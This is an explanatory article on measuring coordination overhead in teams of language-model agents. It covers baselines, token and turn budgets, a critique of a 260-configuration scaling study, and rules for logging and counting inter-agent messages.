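# Measuring coordination overhead in teams of language-model agents

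## What coordination overhead is and which team structures are compared

Coordination overhead is the extra steps, text to read and write, messages, and waiting that a team of AI agents needs for a task, compared with a simpler arrangement, usually a single agent. An agent here is a language model that acts in repeated steps, using tools such as web search and reading the results. Teams of agents have grown large. According to company figures quoted in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 runs up to 300 sub-agents through 4,000 coordinated steps.

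The organisation researchers Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston defined coordination in 1994 as managing the dependencies between activities, and Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, still treats that definition as the classic one. It suggests looking for overhead wherever one piece of work depends on another, because somebody there has to pass something on or wait.

### One small task, done twice

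*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes the log of an agent working alone to craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, the block-building game. The agent looks up the recipe (six blocks of diorite, two by three), moves the blocks to the crafting grid, and crafts the wall. This takes three turns. A turn is one cycle in which an agent reads its input and produces a response or an action.

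Kim and colleagues then give an example with an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work, assigns it to others and combines their results. The orchestrator had one worker research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Only the crafting needed to be a separate job, because looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues name the three jobs but don't count the turns, so the count here is illustrative and deliberately low. The orchestrator uses one turn to assign the recipe and inventory jobs. Those two workers take one turn each, in parallel, and report back. The orchestrator uses another turn to read the reports and send the recipe to the crafting worker, which needs two turns to move the blocks and craft the wall. The orchestrator then uses a last turn to accept the result.

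| | One agent | Orchestrator and three workers |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3 | 7 |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 6 (three assignments, three reports) |
| Elapsed time, if all turns take equally long | 3 turn-lengths | 6 turn-lengths |
| Separate logs to piece together | 1 | 4 |

The crafting worker sits idle for half the run. The lone agent looked up the recipe, but the team writes it out twice and three agents read it. This uses tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write and that providers usually charge for. If the wall comes out wrong, someone has to match up four logs to find out who told the crafting worker what to build.

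Coordination overhead is not a fault in itself. Kim and colleagues contrast the wall task, where it brought no benefit, with a financial research task, where a lone agent worked through news and company filings one search at a time and its research stayed too narrow. Three workers covering news, filings and operations in parallel did much better, and centralised teams raised average accuracy on that benchmark from 0.349 to 0.631.

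### Messages, tool calls and traces

A message goes from one agent to another, while a tool call goes from an agent to something that is not an agent, such as a search engine, a file system or a crafting grid. This distinction can be hard to apply. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that uses tools to create its workers, so a single event is both a tool call and a delegation. The teams in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) used a shared blackboard, a common record that every agent reads and adds to. Most of the information in such a team passes through the blackboard, so a count of addressed messages would miss it. Message counts from two systems are comparable only if both counts use the same definition of a message.

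Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing what agents do. An orchestrator that spends a long turn planning is coordinating, even though it may send no messages, so a message count can understate the overhead it adds. In a team that settles questions by debate, communication and coordination happen together, because the agents use the same rounds of discussion to share findings and decide what to do next.

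A trace is the time-ordered record of a run. Zhang says it should include the creation of sub-agents, delegation, communication, tool use, the return of results, their aggregation and the decision to stop. Every measure in the later sections is derived from the trace, so no formula can recover information missing from it.

The single agent needs a definition too, since it usually serves as the baseline. For Kim and colleagues it is a system with one reasoning loop under one model. It may use tools and criticise its own drafts and still count as one agent. The choice of baseline matters a lot. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems, built on models from 2025, used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Its single agents used about 4 times as many. Against a single agent, then, the multiple falls to just under 4. (Even that is rough, since people probably gave the three kinds of system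 different work.)

### Who assigns, who may refuse, who handles a failure

*When Does Hierarchy Help?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest definitions of team structure because it compares four sets of rules in the same simulated factory, changing only the rules. A Plant agent is at the top, Area agents are in the middle, and Cell agents, which run the machines, are at the bottom.

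| Structure | Who assigns work | Who may refuse it | Who handles a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | The Plant picks a Cell directly | Nobody | The Plant picks again |
| Hierarchical | The Plant picks an Area, the Area picks a Cell | Nobody | The failure goes back up and the Plant reroutes the job |
| Peer-based | Cells bid and a mediated round makes the award | Cells | The mediated process tries to settle it before any fallback |
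| Holonic | Work passes down the same levels as in a hierarchy | Cells | The Area tries a neighbouring Cell, and the Plant steps in only if that fails |

A hierarchy requires one more decision per job than a centralised team, but the agent at the top has fewer options to weigh. A holonic team has the same levels as a hierarchy, but agents at the bottom can refuse work and agents in the middle can make repairs. The name comes from the writer Arthur Koestler, who in 1967 joined the Greek for "whole" to a suffix meaning "part" to describe units that are both.

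The peer-based team in the factory is only partly decentralised, as Wang and colleagues point out, because a mediator still runs the bidding. In the decentralised teams that Kim and colleagues tested, every agent can message every other, and they debate in rounds until they agree. The number of possible channels therefore grows quickly with team size. Ten agents form 45 pairs, whereas an orchestrator with ten workers has only ten channels to manage. Kim and colleagues also tested independent teams, whose members work in isolation until a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. These teams are a useful control because they work in parallel with almost no coordination.

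Team labels vary from paper to paper. The "hierarchical" team of Agachan and colleagues has one Manager who oversees four workers and can send work back. Under the questions in the table, this team is centralised because it has only one level of authority. Asking who assigns work, who may refuse and who handles failures is safer than relying on the label.

"Heterarchical" and "heterogeneous" are easy to confuse. A heterarchical, or peer-based, team has no fixed chain of command, while a heterogeneous, or mixed-model, team has agents that run on different language models. A team can be either one without the other. Agachan and colleagues filled the roles in both their flat and their hierarchical teams from a pool of five models by different developers, so both kinds of team were mixed-model. Wang and colleagues ran their peer-based factory on one model at a time. Anthropic's research system,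 with a Claude Opus 4 lead and Claude Sonnet 4 workers, is centralised and mixed-model.

### What there is to measure

Measures of coordination fall into four families, and the diorite wall is enough to show what each is for.

Communication measures count what the agents exchanged, which for the wall was six messages and the tokens in them. Time measures show what delayed the run, in this case the crafting worker's wait for the recipe. Anthropic describes the same problem at full scale. Its lead agent waits for each batch of workers to finish, so one slow search can block the entire system.

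Audit measures show whether an outsider could reconstruct the run. The factory benchmark illustrates why a system has to be designed to allow this. When a model returns an illegal action, the software replaces it with a safe one and records where the decision came from. Without that record, someone reading the log would think the model had chosen the safe action.

Diagnostic measures identify what went wrong and where. If the team mistakenly builds the wall from five blocks, the recipe worker may have misread the recipe, the orchestrator may have garbled it when passing it on, or the crafting worker may have ignored it. Diagnosis depends heavily on the audit trail. When users told Anthropic that its agents were missing obvious information, its engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor sources or failing tools until they added full tracing.

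The families overlap somewhat. Kim and colleagues left the total message count out of their statistical model because it was so strongly correlated with overhead (above 0.92) that it added little. A high message count and a high overhead therefore often reflect the same finding.

### Before language models

Researchers were studying the communication overhead of agent teams decades before language models. The best-known starting point is *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), which describes how a network of processors with no shared memory can assign tasks. A processor with a task to assign acts as manager and announces it. Idle processors that meet the stated conditions send bids, the manager awards a contract, and the contractor reports back when it has finished. A contractor can also split its task and act as manager for the parts. Smith simulated the protocol on a network of sensors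 that mapped vehicle traffic.

Much of the paper is about the messages and delays that each rule adds. If contractors may refuse an award, every transaction needs at least one more message. Limiting each processor to one open bid removes the need for refusals, but processors then sit idle while their bids are pending. Notifying losing bidders promptly shortens some of those waits but probably multiplies the number of messages. Smith called the choices tentative, but anyone who designs a peer-based team still has to trade messages against delay. Smith's advice to keep contracted tasks fairly large also still applies, because the effort of distributing small tasks outweighs the time saved, as it does for the diorite wall.

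In *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, Horling and Lesser (2005) reviewed the following quarter-century of work on hierarchies, holonic organisations, markets, teams and several other structures. They found no structure that suits every situation. A very flat hierarchy can overload the agent at the top, while a tall one is slow because information has to cross every level. One sensor-network study in the survey found that shorter hierarchies gave more accurate results and taller ones put far less load on any single agent.

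It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language-model agents. Agachan and colleagues point out that programmers of the older systems fixed in code how a component responded to authority, so an order sent a task down and brought a result back. An order to a language model also changes the text the model writes. In their experiment, reports from teams whose Manager could demand revisions contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". The older work is still a good guide to which kinds of overhead to look for, but a weaker guide to how large they will be.

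### Why task success hides the cost

Most evaluations of agent teams report whether the team got the right answer. The same experiment shows what that leaves out. Agachan and colleagues had a flat team and a hierarchical team each write a business report on 43 laptops, with the same roles, models and data. On the accuracy of the technical specifications, which a script could check, the teams scored 4.52 and 4.54 out of 5, a difference well within chance. The hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens. A benchmark that checked only the facts would have called it a draw. (A panel of language-model judges, scoring clarity and usefulness, mildly preferred the cheaper reports.)

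A higher success rate can also be misleading. If a team uses several times as many tokens as a single agent and does better, the score alone doesn't show whether it won because it divided the work well or because it used more tokens. Anthropic's multi-agent system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, but in the company's analysis of a separate web-browsing test, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance by itself. Kim and colleagues tried to address this problem by giving single agents and teams matched budgets.

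Process measures can also mislead when read without the outcome. In one set of factory runs on GPT-5.4, holonic teams stopped after an average of 26 units of simulated time, compared with 78 for centralised teams. But the holonic teams had completed fewer than three of their ten jobs, and 93% of their runs had broken off early.

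## Setting a single-agent baseline and calculating the extra cost

Overhead is the amount the team used minus the amount the baseline used, divided by the amount the baseline used. If one agent takes 4 turns to finish a task and a team takes 12, the overhead is 200%. Choosing the baseline and the unit is harder than the arithmetic, because either choice can change the size of the overhead and sometimes whether the team looks worth running.

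### Same model, same tools, same budget

Ideally, the single agent differs from the team only in having nobody to coordinate with. The first requirement is that it use the same model. *AgentRadio* (2026), which describes a way of keeping agents aware of one another's work on long tasks, compares four agents on Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 62.1%, with one agent on the newer Opus 4.8, which scored 57.2%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordination, because the model changed as well as the number of agents, though it would be useful to someone deciding what to buy. For a team that mixes models, the fairest baseline is usually the strongest member working alone.

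Tools also affect the comparison, especially tools that check answers. An agent that can run its code against tests has a large advantage over one that can't, whether or not it works in a team. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a standard for these comparisons that gives both sides any such checker. One of the published gains that motivated this rule, 96.51% against 57.0%, came from a comparison with unequal tools.

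Budget is harder to get right. Researchers have often compared a team with a model that answers once. But a team of five produces at least five answers, and asking one model five times and taking the majority answer also raises accuracy, without any coordination. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reworks some figures from a study of debate by Choi, Zhu and Li. Averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, five agents debating reached 71.5%, and a majority vote over five answers reached 74.7%. So debate was 4.5 points better than a single answer but about 3 points worse than the vote. The vote also took less computation, since it used the answers the debaters had given before they started debating.

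The same audit covers nine published studies. It includes 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single pass and the study also reported a baseline with repeated answers. Against that second baseline, the team's lead disappeared in 53 of them. (Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits to begin with, so the proportion may not hold for the literature as a whole.)

How many answers should the lone model get? For a debate among *n* agents over *d* rounds, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the number of separate answers that would cost the same tokens:

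k = nd + (d − 1) × n(n − 1) × r

Here *r* is the share of one answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The first term counts the answers the agents write. The second accounts for each agent reading every other agent's last message in each round after the first. With three agents, three rounds and *r* at one half, *k* is 9 + 6 = 15. A baseline of three answers, one per agent, would therefore get only a fifth of the team's tokens.

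The baseline and the team can rarely be matched exactly. To claim that a team is better, you need a baseline that used at least as much as the team did, and to claim that it is no better, you need one that used no more. In *AgentRadio*, the team cost about six times as much as one agent, so the researchers also ran a single agent six times on each task and kept the best result. On a DeepSeek model, the six runs scored 31.4% at $2.52 per task and the team scored 50.8% at $2.46, so the comparison supports the claim that the team is better. On Opus 4.6, the six runs scored 37.9% at $17.76 and the team scored 62.1% at $19.45. Strictly, this baseline cost too little to support the same claim, though it would be surprising if another $1.69 closed a gap of 24 points.

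### Which resource to hold equal

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison could match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent answers, and calls to outside tools. Nobody can match all six at once. A team working in parallel may well use more tokens than a single agent and less time, which gives it a positive overhead in one unit and a negative one in the other. (The diorite team in the previous section managed to lose on both turns and time.)

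*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. It gave each system the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while working towards its answer. At every budget above the lowest, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across models and question sets, and the best kind of team averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the single agent averaged 29.0% and debate averaged 37.0%, but neither could do much useful reasoning with so few tokens.

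Tran and Kiela also have a theoretical reason to expect this. An agent makes its messages out of what it has already read, so a message can't hold more information about the right answer than the material behind it. In symbols, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where Y is the correct answer, C is the full context, M is the message and I measures shared information. So an agent that has the whole context and uses it perfectly can do at least as well as any agent that works from messages. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up as the context gets noisier. I would add that the argument takes the context as given, so it doesn't cover a team that finds material a lone agent would have missed, as happened in the financial research task.

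With the Gemini models, they could only request a thinking budget. A single agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below the requested amount, while a team showed more reasoning across its several calls. Two systems with the same budget may therefore use different amounts, so a comparison should log each system's actual use.

The size of the budget can also change which side wins, even when both sides get the same budget. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) matches the number of actions in two games picked because communication helps in them. In one of these, LP85, five communicating agents with the normal allowance each were still succeeding in 65% of trials at the end. The best of five agents working separately had dropped to zero by level 4, and one agent with five times the normal allowance never got above 10%. But when each team member got only a fifth of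 the normal allowance, so that the whole team had as many actions as one ordinary agent, the team made no progress after the first level and did worse than the single agent.

### The experiment by Kim and colleagues

The study by Kim and colleagues is the fullest worked example of overhead. It tests 260 configurations, each combining one architecture, one model and one benchmark. The five architectures are a single agent; the independent, centralised and decentralised teams from the previous section; and a hybrid team, which has an orchestrator but lets workers exchange some messages directly.

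Four of the benchmarks have 50 to 100 tasks each: Finance Agent (entry-level financial analysis), BrowseComp-Plus (web research), PlanCraft (Minecraft crafting) and Workbench (office tasks such as email and calendars). The other two, SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work), are expensive to run, so Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each.

The models came from three families:

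- OpenAI: GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5
- Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro
- Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5

Newer models have since replaced all nine. Anthropic retired Sonnet 3.7 during the study, which is why the total is 260: nine models on four benchmarks and eight on two, times five architectures. (The published scores for the last two benchmarks actually list nine models, with Gemini 3 Flash added.)

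The single agent and the teams had the same prompts and tools, but it is less clear whether they had the same budget. Kim and colleagues describe matching the maximum total number of iterations by giving the single agent extra rounds to make up for working alone. However, their appendix limits a single agent to 10 iterations. Three decentralised agents get three rounds of three iterations each, for a total of 27, and three centralised workers get three iterations each in up to five rounds, for a total of up to 45 before counting the orchestrator. If those limits applied, the teams had roughly three to five times the single agent's allowance. The teams' losses would still stand, since they lost despite having more iterations, but their wins would be open to doubt.

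### Working out overhead and efficiency

Kim and colleagues calculate overhead from the number of turns. They define efficiency as the success rate divided by the ratio of the team's turns to the single agent's. Their average figures give the following results.

| Architecture | Turns | Overhead | Success rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 0.466 | 0.466 |
| Independent | 11.4 | (11.4 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 58% | 0.370 | 0.370 / (11.4 / 7.2) = 0.234 |
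| Decentralised | 26.1 | (26.1 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 263% | 0.477 | 0.477 / (26.1 / 7.2) = 0.132 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 285% | 0.463 | 0.463 / (27.7 / 7.2) = 0.120 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | (44.3 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 515% | 0.452 | 0.452 / (44.3 / 7.2) = 0.073 |

Kim and colleagues report 0.074 for the hybrid team, presumably because they rounded later in the calculation. The single agent's 0.466 is the average over only the first four benchmarks, so the table leaves out SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

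Efficiency penalizes extra turns heavily. A team that doubled the success rate from 0.3 to 0.6 but took three times as many turns would score 0.2, below the single agent's 0.3. That may be right for routine, low-value work, but it makes little sense where a correct answer is worth far more than the extra turns.

The overhead percentages come from turns, but Kim and colleagues also describe them as counts of messages and as multiples of a token budget. They can't be message counts, because a single agent sends no messages and the formula would divide by zero. Independent agents send no messages either, yet they have an overhead of 58%. That 58% measures duplicated work, since three agents each begin the same job.

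That makes the independent team a useful second baseline. Relative to its 11.4 turns, the overhead is 129% for decentralised teams, 143% for centralised teams and 289% for hybrid ones. These figures come closer to measuring coordination itself, because they exclude the extra turns that come from having three agents instead of one. They are still imperfect, because an orchestrator can also prevent duplication.

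The percentages can't be read as token counts either. Kim and colleagues report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent, 23.9 for decentralised teams, 21.5 for centralised teams and 13.6 for hybrid ones. At a success rate of 0.466, the single agent would use only about 7 tokens per task, which is implausibly few. If it used the study's budget of 4,800 tokens, it would achieve about 0.1 successes per 1,000 tokens. The most likely explanation is an error in the unit. If the figures are successes per million tokens, the single agent used about 6,900 tokens per task and the centralised team about 21,500.

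The budgets still don't match when measured in tokens. Single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often, but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so they must have used about a third of the tokens. The ratios of successes per token imply a token overhead of roughly 190% for decentralised teams, 213% for centralised teams and 383% for hybrid ones. These figures are approximate because they treat the published averages as if they came from one typical task. All three are well below the overhead in turns, which suggests that a typical team turn was shorter than a typical single-agent turn.

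Measuring the extra cost in dollars gives yet another result, because prices differ between providers. Kim and colleagues estimate that each percentage point of success gained by a hybrid team cost about $0.008 with OpenAI's models and $0.024 with Anthropic's.

### Results by task

The success rates in the table are similar overall, but they differ greatly between tasks. The changes below are relative to the single agent, so a rise from 0.349 to 0.631 counts as +80.8%.

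| Benchmark | Single-agent success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 0.349 | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.318 | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench | 0.629 | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.34 | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.52 | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
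| PlanCraft | 0.568 | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Centralised teams match the single agent on average mainly because their large gain in finance offsets their large loss in crafting, so the average is a poor basis for choosing a system for either job.

Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the work can be divided. Financial research can be, but crafting can't, because each step depends on the one before. This explanation fits the two extremes well. They also conclude more generally that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The table supports this rule only loosely. Decentralised teams still gained a little on Workbench, where the single agent's success rate is well above 45%, and centralised teams did worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench, where its rate is well below 45%.

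### How turns grow with team size

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns, T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724, where *n* is the number of agents. Because the exponent is above 1, turns grow faster than the team does. The curve gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. The ten-agent figure is nearly 22 times the single agent's 7.2.

The curve is a poor guide for any particular team. It gives the same value for all three-agent teams, but three independent agents took 11.4 turns and three decentralised agents took 26.1. The main experiment had no team larger than four, so the figures for six and ten agents are extrapolations. Kim and colleagues conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent can do too little reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. In their side experiment with up to nine agents, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

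Other measures grow at different rates. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of coding teams, the number of messages grew as team size to the power of 1.92, which is close to its square. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports the share of working time that agents spend on tool calls directed at other agents or at the shared organisation. This share rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight, more slowly than team size.

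The simple model in *Avalon-M1* helps explain why structure matters. Suppose each channel between two agents takes up a fraction *c* of each agent's time. If every agent talks to every other, the share of time spent coordinating is c(n − 1), which keeps rising as agents join. In a reporting tree, the share is 2c(n − 1)/n, which levels off just below 2c. The measured shares fit the tree model. Measuring them requires no single-agent baseline, but they don't capture work that two agents duplicate without contacting each other.

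### Testing the regression

Kim and colleagues then predicted each configuration's success rate with a regression on the language model's general capability, the number of tools, the team size, the single agent's success rate, the coordination measures (overhead, efficiency and others), and products of some of these. They judged the regression by cross-validated R-squared, the share of the variation in success rate that it predicts in configurations left out of the fitting.

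Capability, tools and team size alone reach 0.360. Adding the coordination measures raises this to 0.363, then adding the single agent's success rate lowers it to 0.358, and adding the products raises it to 0.373. The sixteen extra parameters therefore raise the score by 0.013 in total. Kim and colleagues also cite the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower, in support of the full equation. But the full equation's −236.3 is the worst of the four scores. The best is −243.2, for the version that adds only the coordination measures to capability, tools and team size.

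The coordination measures could add little to the equation because each has one fixed value per architecture. Overhead is 285% for every centralised configuration, whether the model is GPT-5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash and whether the task is finance or crafting. Across all 260 configurations, it takes only five values. Five architectures can differ in at most four independent ways, but the equation includes six such measures, counting team size, so it cannot separate their effects. A repeat of the study should measure overhead separately in each run.

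In the current analysis, overhead has no detectable direct effect on success (coefficient 0.011, p = 0.61). The interaction between overhead and the number of tools isn't significant either (p = 0.21), although it was in an analysis of the first four benchmarks. These results don't establish whether a team with more overhead does worse than a similar team with less, so they don't show that overhead is harmless.

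The 45% threshold comes from the same equation and is the single-agent success rate at which the fitted effect of adding agents turns from positive to negative. It is 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which converts to about 45%. But the 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, which puts the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

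Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, citing a test that accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. Accounting for this matters a great deal because there are only six benchmarks. The term that passes the test (p = 0.004) is the single agent's success rate by itself. Its coefficient is positive, meaning that teams tend to do well where one agent does well, which is much less interesting than the threshold. The claim that teams help less when the single agent is already good depends on a different term, the product of single-agent success and team size, whose p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 under the same test.

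They also checked the threshold on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and found that it predicted correctly for 94% of 16 pairings of model and benchmark. The published scores give 15 out of 16 if the best of the four kinds of team is used for each pairing. The threshold is right for 13 pairings if the four are averaged, and for 12 if only centralised teams are used and a tie counts as no gain. Taking the best of four is generous because, with 20 tasks, each score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so the highest of four will often beat a low baseline by luck.

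The equation also correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, though these came from benchmarks used in the fitting. Kim and colleagues then tested it on web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. For each model, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best, with a success rate of 0.560. The hybrid teams scored between 0.39 and 0.44, and a centralised or decentralised team did better on all three models.

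### What the journal version changed

Kim and colleagues have made more modest claims over time. In January 2026 they still presented 180 configurations on four benchmarks as the source of the "first quantitative scaling principles" for agent systems. Adding SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench reduced the equation's cross-validated R-squared from 0.513 to 0.373, and the strongest interaction, between efficiency and the number of tools, shrank from −0.330 to −0.096.

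Kim, Gu and colleagues published the 2026 *Nature Machine Intelligence* version as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, dropping "science of scaling" from the title. They use the 260 configurations and now call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The abstract no longer mentions the trade-off between tools and coordination, and its second effect now concerns error amplification. It keeps the 94% and 87% figures and presents the equation as a way to choose an architecture within a known domain. Choosing one for a new kind of task still requires running the single agent first.

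## Recording a run and counting its messages

Turns are fairly easy to count because the software that runs an agent handles one turn at a time, but messages are harder. If an orchestrator posts an instruction that five workers read, the person counting has to decide whether that is one message or five. If the orchestrator saves the instruction in a shared file instead, they have to decide whether it counts as a message at all. Because of these choices, two careful people can count the same run and get totals that differ by a factor of four.

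### What to log

It's best to log every event that could carry information from one agent to another and to apply the counting rule afterwards, since nobody can add file reads to a log that left them out. Each entry needs:

- the sender, under a name that stays the same for the whole run
- the receiver, or a list of receivers if the message went to several agents
- the time, ideally both when the sender sent the message and when the receiver read it
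- the size, in characters or bytes
- the token cost, with separate figures for writing and reading

When an agent writes to a file, the entry should list the file as the receiver, and when an agent reads one, as the sender. The entry should also give the file's version, so that an analyst can match each read to the write before it. A resent message should include a pointer to the original. Receivers' names need checking against the list of agents, because language models sometimes write to agents that don't exist, and these messages use tokens without communicating anything.

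Capturing network packets can't replace this log, though it can help find delays. One message may take several packets, and agents that share a process may exchange messages without sending any packets.

### One run, five totals

Here is an invented log of four agents, A to D, writing a small program together. Both copies of B's question reached C.

| Event | Second | From | To | What happened | Tokens |
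|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | B, C, D | Broadcast of the plan | 120 |
| 2 | 5 | B | C | Question about the date format | 40 |
| 3 | 15 | B | C | Automatic resend of event 2 | 40 |
| 4 | 18 | C | B | Answer | 30 |
| 5 | 25 | A | Specification file | Write | 500 |
| 6 | 30 | Specification file | B | Read | 500 |
| 7 | 31 | Specification file | C | Read | 500 |
| 8 | 33 | Specification file | D | Read | 500 |
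| 9 | 60 | Specification file | C | Second read, file unchanged | 500 |
| 10 | 70 | D | A | Report that the work is finished | 60 |

The number of messages in this run could be any of the following.

| Counting rule | Events included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to one named agent, ignoring the resend | 2, 4, 10 | 3 |
| All messages, with the broadcast as one, ignoring the resend | 1, 2, 4, 10 | 4 |
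| All messages, with the broadcast as one, including the resend | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 5 |
| All copies received, with the broadcast as three | 1 (three times), 2, 3, 4, 10 | 7 |
| All copies received, plus file writes and reads | All ten, with event 1 three times | 12 |

The right rule depends on the purpose of the count. An estimate of how much the agents had to write should count the broadcast once and ignore the resend, because the software repeated B's question without having the model write it again. If B had rephrased the question, it would count as a new message. An estimate of how much the agents had to read should count every copy. The four agents wrote 750 tokens in this run and read 2,530, mostly because they opened the specification four times.

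The file also replaced some messages. If A had sent the specification to B, C and D separately, it would have written 1,500 tokens instead of 500, and every total except the last would have been three higher. Counting only messages can therefore make a team that switches from messages to files look as if it has nearly stopped coordinating.

A published count is most useful if it lists direct messages, broadcasts, resends, file writes and file reads separately, so readers can add up the ones they need.

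### Drawing a run as a network

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Giuseppe Destefanis and Tomaso Aste of University College London record the messages and files in each run as a single network, with agents and files as nodes. A message is an arrow from one agent to another, a file write is an arrow from an agent to a file, and a file read is an arrow from a file to an agent. Each arrow has a time, a size in bytes and the number of tokens used. In the invented run, the specification would be a fifth node, with one arrow coming in and four going out.

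Treating files as nodes makes sense because a file remains after an agent writes it. Any number of agents can then read it, in any order, including agents that start after the writer has finished.

Destefanis and Aste ran each agent as a separate process and gave it one tool for sending messages and another for collecting them. A server between the agents logged every message. When the team had finished, the researchers graded its code with a fixed set of tests and used a program to convert the logs into four tables, covering nodes, arrows, turns and runs. The method requires no changes to the agents themselves, so it should work with any system that logs tool calls.

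The network includes only file operations that agents perform with the dedicated file tools, so it has no arrow when an agent reads or writes a file through the command-line shell. Destefanis and Aste put the undercount at about 0.6% of runs, based on ten runs in which the finished program existed but no recorded write could account for it. The true undercount is probably larger, because a shell command that only reads a file leaves no such evidence.

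The token counts for individual arrows are also rough. The software reports output tokens for a whole turn, and the method divides them evenly among the tool calls in that turn. If an agent produces 900 tokens in a turn that saves a long file and opens another, each call gets 450, although nearly all the tokens went into the saved file. For messages, the method estimates tokens from the length of the text instead, so message and file counts aren't strictly comparable. The totals for whole runs don't have this problem, because they come directly from the model's usage figures.

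Counting file reads also requires a rule about which files to include. On one task, teams of eight made 38.8 recorded reads per run, but only about 15 were of files in the team's own workspace.

### The 1,902 runs

Destefanis and Aste collected 1,902 graded runs of two kinds of programming task, all on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the distributed task, they split the specification of one function for processing customer orders into four parts and divided these among the agents, who had to combine them. In the chained task, each agent owned one or more consecutive steps of a data-processing pipeline and knew little about the rest, so agents with neighbouring steps had to agree on what would pass between them.

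Most teams had two, four or eight agents. Single agents were run for comparison, and teams on a longer chain had up to sixteen agents. Some teams were flat, while in others one agent's prompt named it the coordinator. The prompts forbade, allowed or required coordination through shared files. Most configurations had ten runs, and a run succeeded only if the code passed every test. In the main runs the agents could reach the grading material, but a repeat of 244 runs without that access reproduced the findings on coordinators and shared files.

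### How messaging grows

The number of messages on the chained task grew as team size to the power of 1.92. Growth on the distributed task was also steep. With files allowed, teams of two sent 6.1 messages per run, teams of four sent 28.5 and teams of eight sent 71.3. All thirty of these runs succeeded, so teams of eight sent nearly twelve times as many messages as teams of two for the same result.

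Growth close to the square of team size suggests that everybody keeps talking to everybody. Destefanis and Aste argue that much of it comes from introductions, by which they mean the first message from one agent to another. Eight agents can form 56 sender-receiver pairs, so 71.3 messages is only 1.27 per pair, compared with about three per pair in a team of two. The introductions also tend to come early. In one collection of distributed runs, 90% of the pairs that would ever communicate had done so within the first fifth of the messaging period. (In a second collection with identical prompts, teams of eight took about three-fifths of it, which is one reason to repeat such measurements.)

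This account fits the chained task better than the distributed one. Destefanis and Aste also counted lasting partners, which are two agents where at least one sent two or more messages to the other. In teams of eight, where each agent could have up to seven lasting partners, the average was 2.99 on the chained task and 5.47 on the distributed task, so most pairs on the distributed task went beyond an introduction. A first message may also contain much more than a greeting. An agent that opens by sending its part of the specification has already done much of its coordinating, but the instrument can't show this because it doesn't record the content of messages.

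Some of the growth came from agents that had no part to work on. The distributed task had only four parts, so four agents in each team of eight had none. Those four sent 62% of all the messages, averaging 13.7 each per run, while the agents with parts averaged 8.4. Destefanis and Aste attribute this to the spare agents having to ask the others for everything. They kept the overstaffed teams in the study because real projects often have more people than they need, but they accept that they can't separate growth beyond four agents on this task from the shortage of work.

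The longest chain avoids that problem because it has sixteen steps, enough for every agent to own at least one. Teams of four, eight and sixteen agents sent an average of 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages. The average stopped growing after eight agents because the larger teams switched to using mostly broadcasts. In 12 of the 20 runs with sixteen agents, they used only broadcasts.

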